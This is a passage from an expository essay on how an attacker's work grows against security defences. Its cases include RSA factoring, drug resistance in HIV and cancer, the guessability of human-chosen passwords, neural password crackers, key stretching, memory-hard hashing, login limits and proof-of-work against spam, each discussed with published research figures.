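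Salting defends against both methods. The server adds a random string, called a salt, to each password before hashing it, and stores the salt with the hash. Two people with the same password then have different hashes, so the attacker must repeat the search for every user. A table prepared in advance works for only one salt. *Password Security* (Robert Morris and Ken Thompson, 1979) described a 12-bit salt for Unix, which forced anyone preparing tables to make 4,096 versions. A modern 128-bit salt makes such tables impractical and takes 16 bytes per user. It does not slow the search for a particular user's password once the attacker has stolen that user's salt and hash.

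RSA, a widely used public-key system, has no such convenient remedy. Each RSA user publishes the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who can factor the product can work out the private key. The best known method for ordinary computers exploits a lot of mathematical structure, so its cost grows more slowly than exponentially. It is roughly a fixed power of

L = exp((ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

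where N is now the number to be factored. Doubling the length of an RSA key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits raises the exponent in L by only about a third. For a brute-force search, doubling the key length doubles the exponent.

Some of the work in factoring depends only on the size of the number, so an attacker can share it among many keys. *Batch NFS* (Bernstein and Lange, 2014) estimates that chip area multiplied by running time is L^1.704 per key in a large batch, compared with L^1.976 for a key attacked alone. These exponents describe the trend for very long keys and don't give a reliable estimate for 1,024-bit keys.

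In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with human cryptographers, had found a better way to share this work. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026) reports that breaking each additional 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times less computation than with earlier bulk methods, a gain of just under five bits for the attacker. Antipov (2026) writes in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that the shared preparation takes about as much computation as breaking one key, so an attacker with a single target has no reason to use the method. Nobody has yet implemented it, so the thirtyfold figure comes from a mathematical model. Factoring one 1,024-bit key directly would take one processor core between 500,000 and a million years. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more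 remain secure.

### Mutation as parallel guessing

Evolving replicators also search for ways past a defence. When a virus or bacterium copies itself, the copy may contain a random mutation, which occasionally protects it from a drug. A population of N copies therefore makes about N guesses at resistance each generation.

Suppose the chance of the mutation that defeats a particular drug is u per copy, and that each drug requires a different mutation. If the mutations occur independently, the expected number of copies that can resist k drugs at once is N × uᵏ. With a billion copies and a chance of 1 in 100,000 per mutation, the numbers are:

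| Drugs given together | Expected copies resistant to all of them | Population needed to expect one such copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 10 billion |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 10¹⁵ |

Each additional drug multiplies the population that the replicator needs by 100,000, while the patient has to take one more drug and tolerate its side effects. This trade-off favours the defender, as it does with random keys.

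Giving the same drugs one after another loses this advantage. The first drug kills nearly everything but leaves 10,000 resistant copies, which grow back to a billion in 17 doublings. The new population all resists the first drug, and about 10,000 copies also resist the second. After two more rounds of treatment and regrowth, the population resists all three drugs, although a billion copies had only a one-in-a-million chance of producing such a mutant in one generation. The survivors of each drug keep their resistance while the population acquires resistance to the next, just as an attacker who has found the first half of a WPS PIN can keep it while guessing the second.

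The table somewhat understates the risk of resistance, even for drugs given together. Copies with one of the mutations may accumulate before treatment starts, and each needs only the remaining mutations. Double mutants will be more common than N × u² if single mutants can survive for many generations.

### How HIV treatment came to use three drugs

HIV is well suited to this kind of search. It makes about one error for every 30,000 letters of genetic code it copies, so the chance of a particular change at a particular place is roughly 1 in 100,000. In an untreated patient, the virus infects at least ten million new cells a day. Every possible single mutation therefore arises many times a day, but a particular set of three would arise together only about once in 10⁸ days.

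The first HIV drug, zidovudine (AZT), reached patients in the United States in 1987. *HIV with Reduced Sensitivity to Zidovudine (AZT) Isolated During Prolonged Therapy* (Larder, Darby and Richman, 1989) reported resistant virus in people who had taken the drug for six months or more. Resistance to another drug, lamivudine, requires a single mutation, and resistant virus can take over within weeks if a patient receives lamivudine alone. Doctors often added new drugs one at a time as they became available, so the virus could evolve resistance to each drug separately.

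*Treatment with Indinavir, Zidovudine, and Lamivudine in Adults with Human Immunodeficiency Virus Infection and Prior Antiretroviral Therapy* (Gulick, Mellors, Havlir and colleagues, 1997) compared three treatments in 97 patients who had already taken zidovudine. After 24 weeks, the amount of virus in the blood had fallen below 500 copies per millilitre in 28 of 31 patients on all three drugs, 12 of 28 on indinavir alone, and none of 30 on zidovudine with lamivudine.

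The trial's later stages are a more direct test of the argument, because patients in the two weaker groups switched to all three drugs. In the 100-week results, which Gulick and colleagues published in 1998, 78 per cent of those who had started the three drugs together and remained in the analysis were still below 500 copies. Among those who had started them in stages, the share was between 30 and 45 per cent. The groups were small. Treatment with three drugs spread quickly, and US deaths from HIV fell by almost half between 1996 and 1997.

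The number of drugs is only a rough measure of the number of barriers. Many patients now take just two, dolutegravir and lamivudine, and their virus rarely becomes resistant. Dolutegravir is difficult to escape with a single mutation, so one drug can be as strong a barrier as several. A patient on three drugs can also end up with only one by accident after stopping treatment. Efavirenz, an older HIV drug, may stay in the blood for more than a week, while the drugs taken with it disappear sooner, so the virus then has only efavirenz to overcome.

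### When one mutation defeats both drugs

Cancer cells also replicate and mutate. Targeted drugs block a protein that a tumour depends on, but they often stop working within months. In *Evolutionary dynamics of cancer in response to targeted combination therapy*, Bozic, Reiter, Allen and colleagues (2013) modelled this with a branching process, in which every cell divides, mutates or dies at random with fixed probabilities. They first studied 20 melanoma patients taking the drug vemurafenib, then applied the model to other patients with melanoma, pancreatic cancer or colorectal cancer.

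In a typical case, tumour cells divide at a rate of 0.14 a day and die at 0.13, so the tumour grows by about 1 per cent a day. Each letter of DNA has a one-in-a-billion chance of mutating when a cell divides, and about 50 different mutations can defeat a given drug. The chance that a division produces resistance to one drug is therefore u = 5 × 10⁻⁸.

A tumour that grows to M cells at these rates goes through about 14M divisions, because most new lines of cells soon die out. For the same reason, only about one new mutant in 14 founds a lasting line. The two factors cancel, so the expected number of resistant lines is uM. A tumour of a billion cells, about the size of a grape, has around 50 resistant lines before treatment begins, so a single drug is almost certain to fail.

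The same rates give a rough estimate of the chance that a tumour already contains a lasting line of cells that two drugs together cannot kill:

| Tumour cells | No single mutation defeats both drugs | One possible mutation defeats both drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 63% |
| 10 billion | 1.4% | More than 99.9% |
| 100 billion | 14% | Almost 100% |

The middle column accounts for single mutants accumulating while the tumour grows, which makes double mutants several hundred times more common than u²M. Even so, two drugs have a good chance of working on all but the largest tumours. Bozic and colleagues also found that two drugs should control the disease for most patients if no single mutation defeats both, and that patients with very large tumours need three. Giving two drugs in sequence was much less effective than giving them together.

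The right-hand column assumes that a change to one DNA letter, out of more than six billion in a human cell, makes the cell resistant to both drugs. This destroys the benefit for most patients, because resistance no longer requires two rare mutations, and a tumour with a billion cells probably already has one that carries the shared mutation.

The melanoma drugs dabrafenib and trametinib, used together, illustrate the problem. They block different proteins in the same chain of growth signals, so a cell that restores the signal further along can escape both. In a trial of 423 patients, Long and colleagues (2015), in *Dabrafenib and trametinib versus dabrafenib and placebo for Val600 BRAF-mutant melanoma*, found that the disease typically began to progress again after 11.0 months on both drugs and 8.8 months on dabrafenib alone. Patients clearly benefited from the second drug, but by far less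 than they should have if the two barriers were independent.

Barriers multiply an attacker's work only if the attacker must get past all of them at once and getting past one does not help with the others. Let c be the chance that a single change defeats every barrier, and u the chance of defeating each one separately. The chance of defeating k barriers is then about c + uᵏ. Adding barriers shrinks uᵏ but does not change c. If u is 1 in 100,000 and c is 1 in a billion, c is already ten times u², so a third barrier of the same kind would barely lower the attacker's chance of success.

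The same applies to logging in with a password and a six-digit code from a phone. The code multiplies the work by a million for someone who must guess both together. But it adds almost no protection against a fake login page that collects both and passes them to the real site within seconds.

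## Passwords that people choose

An eight-character password has 52.6 bits of security if a computer picks the characters at random. Length determines how many passwords are possible, but people use only a small, predictable part of them, and attackers guess those first. For example, any competent attacker tries "password", which also has eight characters, within the first few guesses.

For the same reason, an extra character often adds little security. Someone who has to lengthen "monkey" may well choose "monkey1", and cracking programs try such changes. John the Ripper, which dates from the 1990s, has rules that turn "john" into "John", "J0HN" and "nhoj". If a program tries the ten most common endings after each word on its list, one more character multiplies its work by about ten instead of 95. A user who picked the most common ending gains even less, because the program tries that one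 first.

### Measuring how hard people's passwords are to guess

The average number of guesses is a poor measure here. In 2009 hackers leaked 32 million passwords from the gaming website RockYou. The most popular was "123456", but more than twenty users had what looked like random 128-bit strings. Those users alone raise the average to at least 2¹⁰⁶ guesses, although a real attacker would give up on them.

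Shannon entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, has a different problem. It is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a password, where each question can be about any group of passwords, such as those that begin with a vowel. An attacker who could ask such questions could find the password one part at a time, as on TENEX, but a good hash prevents this.

Joseph Bonneau, in *The science of guessing* (2012), therefore proposed measures for an attacker who is content with the easier accounts. Rank the passwords by popularity, so that a fraction p₁ of users have the most common one, p₂ the next, and so on. The best attack on a large number of accounts tries the passwords in this order on each of them. Bonneau describes it with these quantities:

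- The success rate λ(β) = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_β is the fraction of accounts that β guesses per account will open.
- The work factor μ(α) is the smallest number of guesses per account that will open a fraction α of the accounts.
- The guesswork G(α) is the average number of guesses per account for an attacker who aims for α but leaves each account as soon as it opens.

To convert these into bits, Bonneau asks how many equally likely passwords would give the attacker the same result. With N equally likely passwords, β guesses succeed with probability β/N. Setting this equal to λ(β) gives N = β/λ(β), or log₂(β/λ(β)) bits. The work factor likewise converts to log₂(μ(α)/α) bits. A random secret has the same number of bits whatever share of the accounts the attacker wants, but people's passwords have more bits against an attacker who wants a larger share.

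### Seventy million Yahoo accounts

With Yahoo's cooperation, Bonneau put a server in front of the company's login system for 48 hours in May 2011. The server added the same secret random string to every password, hashed the result and counted how often each hash occurred. Identical passwords had identical hashes, but destroying the string afterwards made the hashes useless for testing guesses. The server recorded 69,301,337 users.

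| Attacker's plan | Share of accounts opened | Guesses per account | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try the most common password | 1.08% | 1 | 6.5 |
| Try the ten most common | 1.8% | 10 | 9.1 |
| Open a quarter of accounts | 25% | 55,000 | 17.7 |
| Open half | 50% | 2.1 million | 22.0 |
| Open three quarters | 75% | 106 million | 27.1 |

The last two rows are less certain than the others because they depend on a statistical model of rare passwords. Half of the users had less protection than four random keyboard characters would give. At a trillion guesses a second, an attacker could make 2.1 million guesses at each of a million accounts in about two seconds.

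Bonneau compared hundreds of groups of users and found none with strong passwords. By the guesswork measure, the difficulty of guessing half of a group's passwords ranged from 17.0 to 26.6 bits across the groups. People who had stored a payment card with Yahoo avoided the most popular passwords more often, so ten guesses per account would open about 0.7 per cent of their accounts instead of 1.8 per cent. But an offline attacker would guess half of their passwords about as easily as half of other users' passwords.

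Attackers don't need to know much about their victims either. In the worst mismatch that Bonneau tested, the 1,000 passwords most popular with Vietnamese speakers opened 2.1 per cent of French speakers' accounts, while the best French list opened 10.0 per cent, or 4.8 times as many. A single list for the whole world was never worse than the best list for a language by more than a factor of 2.2.

Yahoo's data also allow a comparison between a registration form with no minimum password length and one that required six characters and showed a strength indicator. Users of the stricter form had about one more bit of security against an attacker who wanted half the accounts, but slightly less against one who made only a few guesses. Blocki and Liu (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Statistical Analysis of Empirical Password Datasets*, calculated that eight guesses would open between 1.6 and 1.9 per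 cent of accounts with the minimum and between 1.4 and 1.6 per cent without it. This may be because people who would have chosen various shorter passwords settled on the same few six-character ones.

### A steep power law

Blocki, Harsha and Zhou, in *On the Economics of Offline Password Cracking*, fitted a simple curve to the Yahoo data. It gives the fraction of accounts that an attacker opens with t guesses per account as

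λ(t) = 0.0211 × t^0.2166.

This is a version of Zipf's law, which describes how quickly frequency falls with rank, for example among the words of a language. It is also a power law, in the sense used in the table of returns at the start. Doubling the number of guesses multiplies the share of accounts the attacker opens by 2^0.2166, or about 1.16. To double that share, the attacker needs 2^(1/0.2166), or about 25, times as many guesses.

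| Share of accounts opened | Guesses per account | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,300 | |
| 20% | 32,000 | 25-fold |
| 30% | 210,000 | 6.5-fold |
| 40% | 790,000 | 3.8-fold |
| 50% | 2.2 million | 2.8-fold |

The number of guesses grows more slowly than exponentially with the share of accounts opened. Exponential growth would multiply it by the same factor for every ten percentage points, but here the factor falls from 25 to less than three. If it had stayed at 25, opening half the accounts would have taken about 480 million guesses per account instead of 2.2 million.

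The attacker still gets much less from each further guess. Unlike the thief at the four-digit safe, a password guesser has a worse chance after each failure, because the failure makes it more likely that the user chose something unusual. By the fitted curve, the next guess at a remaining account has about one chance in 55,000 of succeeding once 10 per cent of the accounts are open, and about one in ten million once half are open.

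These figures are approximate. The curve predicts that the first guess opens 2.1 per cent of accounts, about twice what Bonneau measured. A second fitting method that Blocki and colleagues tried gave an exponent of 0.1811, which would mean that doubling the share takes 46 times as many guesses instead of 25. The exponent also depends on sample size. It fell from 0.2843 for 15 million users to 0.2277 for 60 million, though Blocki and colleagues consider it stable at that size.

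Researchers also disagree about whether Zipf's law fits password choices. *Investigating the Distribution of Password Choices* (2011) concluded that three of the password lists it tested, including RockYou's, were unlikely to follow the law exactly. Bonneau rejected a power law for the Yahoo data, partly because the fitted parameters changed with the sample size. He used a more flexible distribution instead, but a statistical test rejected that too.

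The disagreement between the fitted curve and Bonneau's model matters most for rare passwords. Under the curve, cracking 75 per cent of accounts takes 14 million guesses per account, while under the model it takes 106 million. The curve also implies that 55 million guesses per account would crack every password, which cannot be right if some users have random passwords. Blocki and Liu bounded the success rate without choosing a curve, by finding the highest and lowest rates possible under any distribution statistically consistent with the Yahoo sample. At 67 million guesses per account, the true rate was between 62 and 78 per cent.

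A larger sample would narrow this range but could not settle the question. About 42 per cent of the Yahoo users had a password that nobody else in the sample had. Some of those passwords may be only slightly unusual and others may be random strings that nobody could ever guess, but both kinds appear once in the data. The power law therefore describes the first half of the accounts reasonably well, but for the last quarter it is little more than a guess.

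### Programs that learn what people choose

A real attacker can only estimate how passwords rank by likelihood. Older programs combine word lists with handwritten rules. Newer ones train a neural network on leaked passwords to predict each character from those before it. After "monke", for instance, the network should give "y" a high probability. Multiplying the probabilities of all the characters gives the probability of the whole password. The search space is as large as before, but the attacker can try likely passwords earlier, including many that appear on no list.

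In *PassGPT+*, Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari (2026) started with GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI had trained on web text. They trained it further on about 9.5 million RockYou passwords, which took 30 hours on one inexpensive graphics card. They then tested whether it could produce 2.4 million passwords from the same leak that were not in the training data. For comparison, the table includes PassGPT, an earlier model that learned from passwords alone, and Hashcat, a standard program with hand-written rules.

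| Guesses | PassGPT+ | PassGPT | Hashcat | PassGPT+ successes per 1,000 guesses since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.78% | 0.50% | 0.69% | 18.6 |
| 10 million | 5.66% | 4.25% | 4.65% | 12.9 |
| 100 million | 22.53% | 19.37% | Not reported | 4.5 |

A set of 100 million random strings of up to ten characters would have about one chance in 250,000 of including even one of these passwords, whereas PassGPT+ found more than half a million with the same number of guesses.

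The returns in this test are much better than logarithmic. Going from one to ten million guesses added 4.9 percentage points, and going from ten to 100 million added 16.9. This is probably because the test excluded every password in the training data, which removed nearly all the popular ones. An attack on real accounts gets its easiest successes from those. The remaining passwords are closer to equally likely, so the search begins more like one for random secrets, with nearly linear returns. But the last column shows that successes per guess were already falling, and the total cannot exceed 100 per cent.

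The results can't be compared directly with the Yahoo curve. Anand and colleagues counted each different password once, however many people used it, so 22.53 per cent is a share of different passwords, not of accounts. They also tested only passwords of at most ten characters and ran each experiment once.

PassGPT+ reduces an attacker's effort only modestly compared with PassGPT. Interpolating between PassGPT+'s results suggests that it would need roughly 75 million guesses to find as many passwords as PassGPT found with 100 million, a saving of less than half a bit. It's unclear how much of this came from GPT-2's knowledge of language, because the new model was also larger and trained for longer. Its success on newer passwords is more worrying for defenders. Although it was trained on passwords from 2009, it found 17.72 per cent of a test set from a 2020 leak with 100 million guesses.

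General language models did much worse in *When Intelligence Fails* (Rehman, Shah and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave three models invented profiles with details such as name, birth date and hobbies, and asked for ten likely passwords for each. The best model was right for 1.34 per cent of 20,000 profiles, compared with 17 to 31 per cent for conventional methods. All three models were small and already old, and the passwords were also invented, so the experiment tells us little about what the best current models could do. GPT-2 is small and old too, so the more likely lesson is that a model needs training on real passwords.

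Better programs could still save attackers a lot of work. Blocki and Liu found that none of the cracking programs they considered could open more than 14 per cent of the accounts in a leak from the web host 000webhost with 8.4 million guesses per account. With the same number of guesses, an attacker who knew exactly how popular each password was would open at least 39 per cent. Attackers can get part of that knowledge from passwords that have already leaked. In another leak, an attacker who had ten million of a site's passwords could open 10.7 percentage points more of the remaining accounts than one who had a million, with the same number of guesses. Each leak therefore reduces the work of later searches, even if computers get no faster.

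### Where added strength changes nothing

Making a password harder to guess is useful only if it stops an attack that would otherwise have succeeded. Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot argue in *Pushing on String* that it usually doesn't. Online attacks go through the login page, where the server can limit the number of tries. They estimate that a password that withstands a million guesses is safe from such attacks. They also estimate that an offline attacker can make at least 100 trillion guesses per account, assuming 1,000 graphics cards that each make ten billion guesses a second and work for four months on a million accounts. An RTX 5090 can make 340 billion guesses a second against a fast hash, which would make the figure about 35 times higher.

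A password between these thresholds is stronger than it needs to be against online guessing but too weak against offline guessing. Suppose a user's password withstands exactly a million guesses, and the user adds four random characters. This multiplies the attacker's work by 81 million, but the result is below 100 trillion guesses, so the password still withstands online attacks and falls to offline ones. The attacker's work grew exponentially with the added characters without making the user any safer, so the fourth premise, that the step is the right unit of gain, fails across the whole gap of about 27 bits.

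Florêncio and colleagues' second argument is that once an intruder controls enough of a company's accounts, the strength of the remaining passwords makes little difference to the company. The intruder can use one account to get into others, for instance by sending convincing emails to coworkers. In one corporate network of more than 100,000 machines, researchers found that 98 per cent of the machines could each be used to take over 1,000 more. Florêncio and colleagues estimate that an intruder with 10 per cent of a company's accounts can reach practically everything.

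If employees chose passwords as Yahoo's users did, an attacker could guess the passwords of 10 per cent of accounts with about 1,300 guesses at each. A company that allowed a million online guesses per account would lose its network long before the attacker reached that limit. *Pushing on String* recommends strict limits on login attempts and a list of forbidden common passwords, both of which protect the users whose passwords are easiest to guess. Rules about length and character types burden everyone and do not protect enough accounts. Carnegie Mellon University required passwords to have at least eight characters and include all four character types, yet 48 per cent were guessed within 100 trillion attempts. Another study tested eight sets of rules, and under every one at least 10 per cent of passwords were guessed within 100 billion attempts.

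### Phishing and stolen password files

Many attackers steal passwords instead of guessing them. In phishing, they trick people into typing their passwords into a fake login page. Malicious software can also record a password as its owner types it. Neither method takes more effort for a random 20-character password than for "123456", so the third premise, that no shortcut exists, is false.

Bonneau's dissertation, *Guessing human-chosen secrets* (2012), cites a study for the telecoms company Verizon that attributed nearly a third of corporate data breaches to stolen login details. Attackers had guessed over a quarter of those details, so guessing accounted for roughly one breach in twelve, though the proportions may have changed since. In 2011, intruders broke into the security company RSA by sending phishing emails to two small groups of employees, and RSA had to recall all its SecurID login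 tokens.

The main reply to Florêncio and colleagues is that attackers keep stealing password files, so protection against offline guessing is worth having for anyone who can get it. Blocki and colleagues list several large cases. Intruders took the hashes of 500 million Yahoo passwords in 2014, but the public did not learn of it until 2016, so users had no reason to change their passwords before then. In 2015 attackers stole nearly 40 million hashes from the dating site Ashley Madison. The site had protected most of the passwords with a slow hash but mistakenly left some with a fast one, and a group of hobbyists cracked about 11 million of the fast hashes in ten days.

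The argument about 10 per cent of accounts is also much weaker for a public website than for a company network, because access to one Yahoo user's account does not usually give an intruder access to another's. A strong password still benefits its user when half of the other accounts have been compromised, especially if the user has the same password on other sites. *Pushing on String* acknowledges this benefit but leaves it out of its model, which considers only the administrator of a single site.

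Not all offline attackers have 1,000 graphics cards and four months, either. Someone with a single RTX 5090 and one day could make about 29 billion guesses at each of a million accounts with a fast hash. A password that withstands a trillion guesses would survive this attack, although it lies well inside the gap. Some attackers will also stop earlier because further guesses cost more than they expect to earn. The upper threshold is therefore gradual, and added strength within the gap has some value, but probably not much against a fast hash.

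An individual can cross the whole gap at once, with almost no effort, by using twelve random characters from a password manager. There are billions of times as many such passwords as the 100 trillion guesses in Florêncio and colleagues' estimate. A company cannot count on all its employees doing this, so it has to protect the password file or make each guess take more computation.

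## Defences that cost the defender as much as the attacker

Key stretching deliberately slows each password check, so that each guess takes the attacker longer. In its simplest form, the server hashes the password together with its salt, then keeps hashing the result until it has done c rounds, and stores only the final value. When someone logs in, the server runs the same c rounds on the typed password and compares the result with the stored value. Each round needs the output of the previous one, so an attacker who has stolen the password file also has to compute all c rounds for every guess.

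Kelsey, Schneier and colleagues (1997) introduced the term "key stretching" in *Secure Applications of Low-Entropy Keys* and measured the gain in bits. Stretching an s-bit key by t bits makes it as hard to find by brute force as a key of s + t bits. Making each check c times slower therefore adds log₂ c bits, so a thousandfold slowdown adds about ten.

But the server does the same extra work at every login, so each further bit also doubles the defender's computing. A user can add 6.6 bits with one more random character. To add as much by stretching, the server has to make every check 95 times slower. An ordinary processor can compute about ten million hashes a second with SHA-256, a common hash function, which gives these delays:

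| Random characters to match | Rounds needed | Delay at each login |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 0.01 milliseconds |
| 2 | 9,025 | 0.9 milliseconds |
| 3 | 857,375 | 0.09 seconds |
| 4 | 81 million | 8 seconds |
| 5 | 7.7 billion | 13 minutes |

A defender can add the equivalent of three password characters at almost no cost, but adding the equivalent of five is infeasible. This is the exponential expense in Sourbut's remark, except that here the defender bears it too.

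Doubling the number of hashing rounds doubles the work for both the server and the attacker. The server still does much less in total, because it makes one check per login while the attacker makes one per guess. If a user logs in 1,000 times and the attacker needs 2.2 million guesses, the attacker computes 2,200 times as many hashes as the server does for that account. This ratio is the same for any number of rounds. Stretching helps only because the attacker may run out of computing power at a number of rounds the server can still handle.

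Making each password check 1,000 times slower reduces the number of accounts an attacker can break into by much less than a factor of 1,000. *Economics, power laws, and hacking* describes an attacker who can try the 1,000 most common passwords on every account. If the server makes each check 1,000 times slower, the attacker can try only the most common one. Under a typical power law, that password opens a 24th as many accounts as all 1,000 did. Under the curve fitted to Yahoo's passwords, the reduction is only about 4.5-fold.

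### Making guesses use memory

The Unix system that introduced salts in 1979 ran its cipher 25 times for each password. Niels Provos and David Mazières made the number adjustable in bcrypt, published in 1999. The setting is an exponent, so 12 means 2¹², or 4,096, rounds. Raising it by one doubles the rounds, which adds one bit to the work of guessing a password. PBKDF2, another widely used method, repeats an ordinary hash as many times as the server's owner chooses.

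Both methods need very little memory, so an attacker can fit many copies of the circuit on one specialised chip. Blocki and colleagues give the example of the Antminer S9, a Bitcoin machine that cost about $3,000 and computed 14 trillion SHA-256 hashes a second. Hashing that keeps a user waiting for one second on an ordinary processor would take such a machine less than a millionth of a second. Each hash the defender adds therefore adds one hash to each of the attacker's guesses, but the attacker pays much less per hash.

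Colin Percival designed scrypt in 2009 to need a lot of memory, because memory costs about the same on any chip. The function first fills τ blocks of memory, computing each block from the one before. It then takes about τ further steps, each of which reads a block whose position depends on the result so far. An attacker who has kept only some of the blocks has to recompute the missing ones repeatedly.

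Each guess therefore occupies about τ blocks of memory for about τ steps. The cost of the hardware depends on how much of it a guess uses and for how long, so it grows roughly as τ × τ = τ². Doubling the running time quadruples the attacker's cost. Blocki and colleagues estimate the cost of one guess, in units of a single hash, as

k = τ + τ²/3000,

where the first term is the computing and the second is the memory. At 2²⁰ steps, which take about a tenth of a second, a guess costs 350 times as much as it would with repeated hashing alone. At one second, it costs about 3,300 times as much.

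Each bit now multiplies the user's wait by about 1.41 instead of 2, and matching one random character takes 9.7 times as long instead of 95. The wait still grows exponentially with the number of bits, because the attacker's cost grows only as the square of the wait, as in Merkle's scheme. But the server has to provide the memory too, and a hundred simultaneous logins need a hundred times as much as one. The squared advantage therefore applies to the user's wait but not to the defender's spending on hardware.

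Scrypt reads memory in an order that depends on the password, which is a weakness because another program on the same machine may be able to detect that order. Argon2, which Alex Biryukov, Daniel Dinu and Dmitry Khovratovich designed, has a version called Argon2i that reads memory in an order unrelated to the password. Researchers have found ways to compute several functions of this kind with less memory than their designers intended. Another version, Argon2id, combines password-dependent and password-independent reads.

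A later proposal, *Cost-Asymmetric Memory Hard Password Hashing* (2022), tries to increase the attacker's work per guess relative to the server's work per login. The server stops each user's hash at a random point and does not record where. A correct password produces a match at that point, but the attacker has to run a wrong guess to the end before rejecting it. If the stopping points are evenly spread, a correct password matches about halfway through on average, so the attacker does up to twice as much work per guess as the server does per login, a gain of at most one bit.

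### When a paying attacker gives up

How slow a check has to be depends on what an account is worth. In Blocki and colleagues' model, the attacker knows how popular each password is, tries them in that order and wants only to make money. Let v be the value of an account and k the cost of a guess. If a share λ of accounts is already open and a share p of users have the next password on the list, the next guess at a remaining account succeeds with probability p/(1 − λ). The attacker should stop when

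v × p/(1 − λ) < k,

that is, when the guess costs more than it can be expected to earn.

On the Yahoo curve, the account value needed to justify another guess rises until 78 per cent of accounts have been cracked, where it peaks at 22.5 million times the cost of a guess, and then falls. If an account is worth more than this peak, the attacker has no reason to stop and cracks every password that follows the curve, though the rarest passwords may not follow it.

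To express the threshold in money, they used a 2013 estimate of $7 × 10⁻¹⁵ per hash on Bitcoin hardware. Reported black-market prices were $0.70 to $1.20 for a Yahoo password and $4 to $30 in an older survey of stolen passwords. If other companies' users chose passwords as Yahoo's did, the threshold works out as follows:

| Protection | Rounds | Bits added | Account value above which the attacker never stops |
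|---|---|---|---|
| Dropbox (bcrypt) | 256 | 8 | 0.004 cents |
| Ashley Madison (bcrypt) | 4,096 | 12 | 0.06 cents |
| LastPass (PBKDF2) | 100,000 | 16.6 | 1.6 cents |
| One-second delay (PBKDF2) | 10 million | 23.3 | $1.58 |

The model counts a round of bcrypt as one hash, although it takes far more computation, so the first two values are much too low. But hashing has become cheaper, and at Bitcoin miners' prices in November 2026, a hash costs about 16,000 times less than the 2013 estimate. An attacker with equally efficient chips for PBKDF2 would not be deterred by a one-second delay if the account were worth more than a hundredth of a cent.

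Blocki and colleagues also calculated limits that do not depend on the shape of the curve. About half of Yahoo's users shared a password with at least two others in the sample. If an account is worth the cost of 700 million guesses, an attacker gains by trying any password that more than one person in 700 million uses. Some rarer passwords may have appeared three times by chance, but on average these account for at most 0.5 per cent of users. The attacker would therefore crack at least 51 per cent of the passwords. At the 2013 price, 700 million guesses against an account protected by 100,000 rounds cost 49 cents.

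Memory-hard functions such as scrypt do much better in the same model. If an account is worth 10,000 guesses, the attacker cracks at most 22.2 per cent of passwords whatever the shape of the curve, and about 6 per cent if the Yahoo curve is right. Blocki and colleagues conclude that a memory-hard function could achieve this without making users wait a full second. By their cost formula, that is true for an account worth $1.20, which needs a delay of about 0.7 seconds, but not for one worth $4, which needs 1.3 seconds. With repeated hashing alone, the $1.20 account would need a delay of nearly half an hour.

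These estimates assume that the attacker is after money and that every account is worth the same. A government that wants one person's messages may keep guessing long after a thief would have stopped.

### Capping the number of guesses

A limit on login attempts caps the number of guesses instead of making each one more expensive. The server only has to count recent failures for each account. With ten tries per account, an attacker can open about 1.8 per cent of accounts like Yahoo's, however much the attacker spends. To cut an attacker from 2.1 million guesses per account to ten by stretching, the server would have to make every password check 210,000 times slower.

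The cap on failed attempts lets anyone lock a user out by typing wrong passwords on purpose. It also leaves an attacker who doesn't care which accounts open free to make ten guesses at every one. Across the 69 million Yahoo users in Bonneau's sample, that would open about 1.2 million accounts. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* therefore requires sites to reject common passwords as well as limit failed attempts. The list of forbidden passwords doesn't have to be very long, since an online attacker runs out of tries before reaching the less common ones.

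NIST also requires a password to have at least 15 characters if it is the only safeguard, or eight if the site also requires a second factor, such as a code from a phone. Sites must not demand mixtures of character types or regular password changes. They must salt and hash each password, and should make the hash as slow as practical and slower still as computers improve. NIST does not require a memory-hard function, although Blocki and colleagues had urged standards bodies to require one.

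A limit on login attempts is useless against an attacker who has stolen the password file. NIST therefore recommends an additional hashing or encryption step with a random secret key, which the server stores separately from the passwords, preferably in dedicated hardware. A thief who has only the file would then have to guess the key as well. With a 128-bit key, this step adds far more work for the thief than any amount of stretching could, and almost no extra computation at login. The gain disappears if the thief also gets the key, so stretching is still worthwhile as a backup.

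### Charging for email in computation

Making an action slow can also deter people who want to repeat it millions of times. *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed requiring senders to solve a moderately hard puzzle for each email. The puzzle depends on the message, the recipient and the time, so a spammer cannot reuse a solution. The paper's example takes ten seconds to solve and a hundredth of a second to check. Approved bulk senders could pay a fee for a shortcut, and recipients could exempt their regular correspondents.

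Adam Back proposed a simpler version called Hashcash in 1997, without knowing of Dwork and Naor's work. The sender combines the recipient's address and the date with a number, and keeps changing the number until the hash of the whole string begins with, say, 20 zero bits. This takes about a million (2²⁰) tries on average, while the recipient checks the answer with one hash. Each further zero bit doubles the sender's work without adding to the recipient's. As Back (2002) notes in *Hashcash*, a server can raise the difficulty when it is busy, but the scheme favours whoever has the fastest processor.

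Between sender and recipient, this exchange rate is as good as that of a random key. But honest senders have to solve the same puzzles as spammers, so the puzzles must be hard enough to stop spam without stopping legitimate email. Laurie and Clayton looked for such a level of difficulty in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004). They estimated that an average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists.

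They first considered a spammer who buys computers that each cost about a dollar a day to run. If advertisers paid a tenth of a cent per email, as they once had, spam would remain profitable unless each machine was limited to 2,000 emails a day, so a puzzle would have to take 43 seconds. That limit is 33 times what the average honest sender needs, but spammers would buy fast machines. Even with puzzles designed to depend on memory speed, which varies less than processor speed, the fastest machines were four times as fast as the slowest, which left honest senders with slow machines a margin of only about eightfold.

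Spammers can also use other people's computers. If they controlled a million hijacked machines, cutting spam to 1 per cent of legitimate email would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, with puzzles that take nearly six minutes each. That limit is only four times the honest average. The machines' owners might never notice, because the puzzles could be solved in the background.

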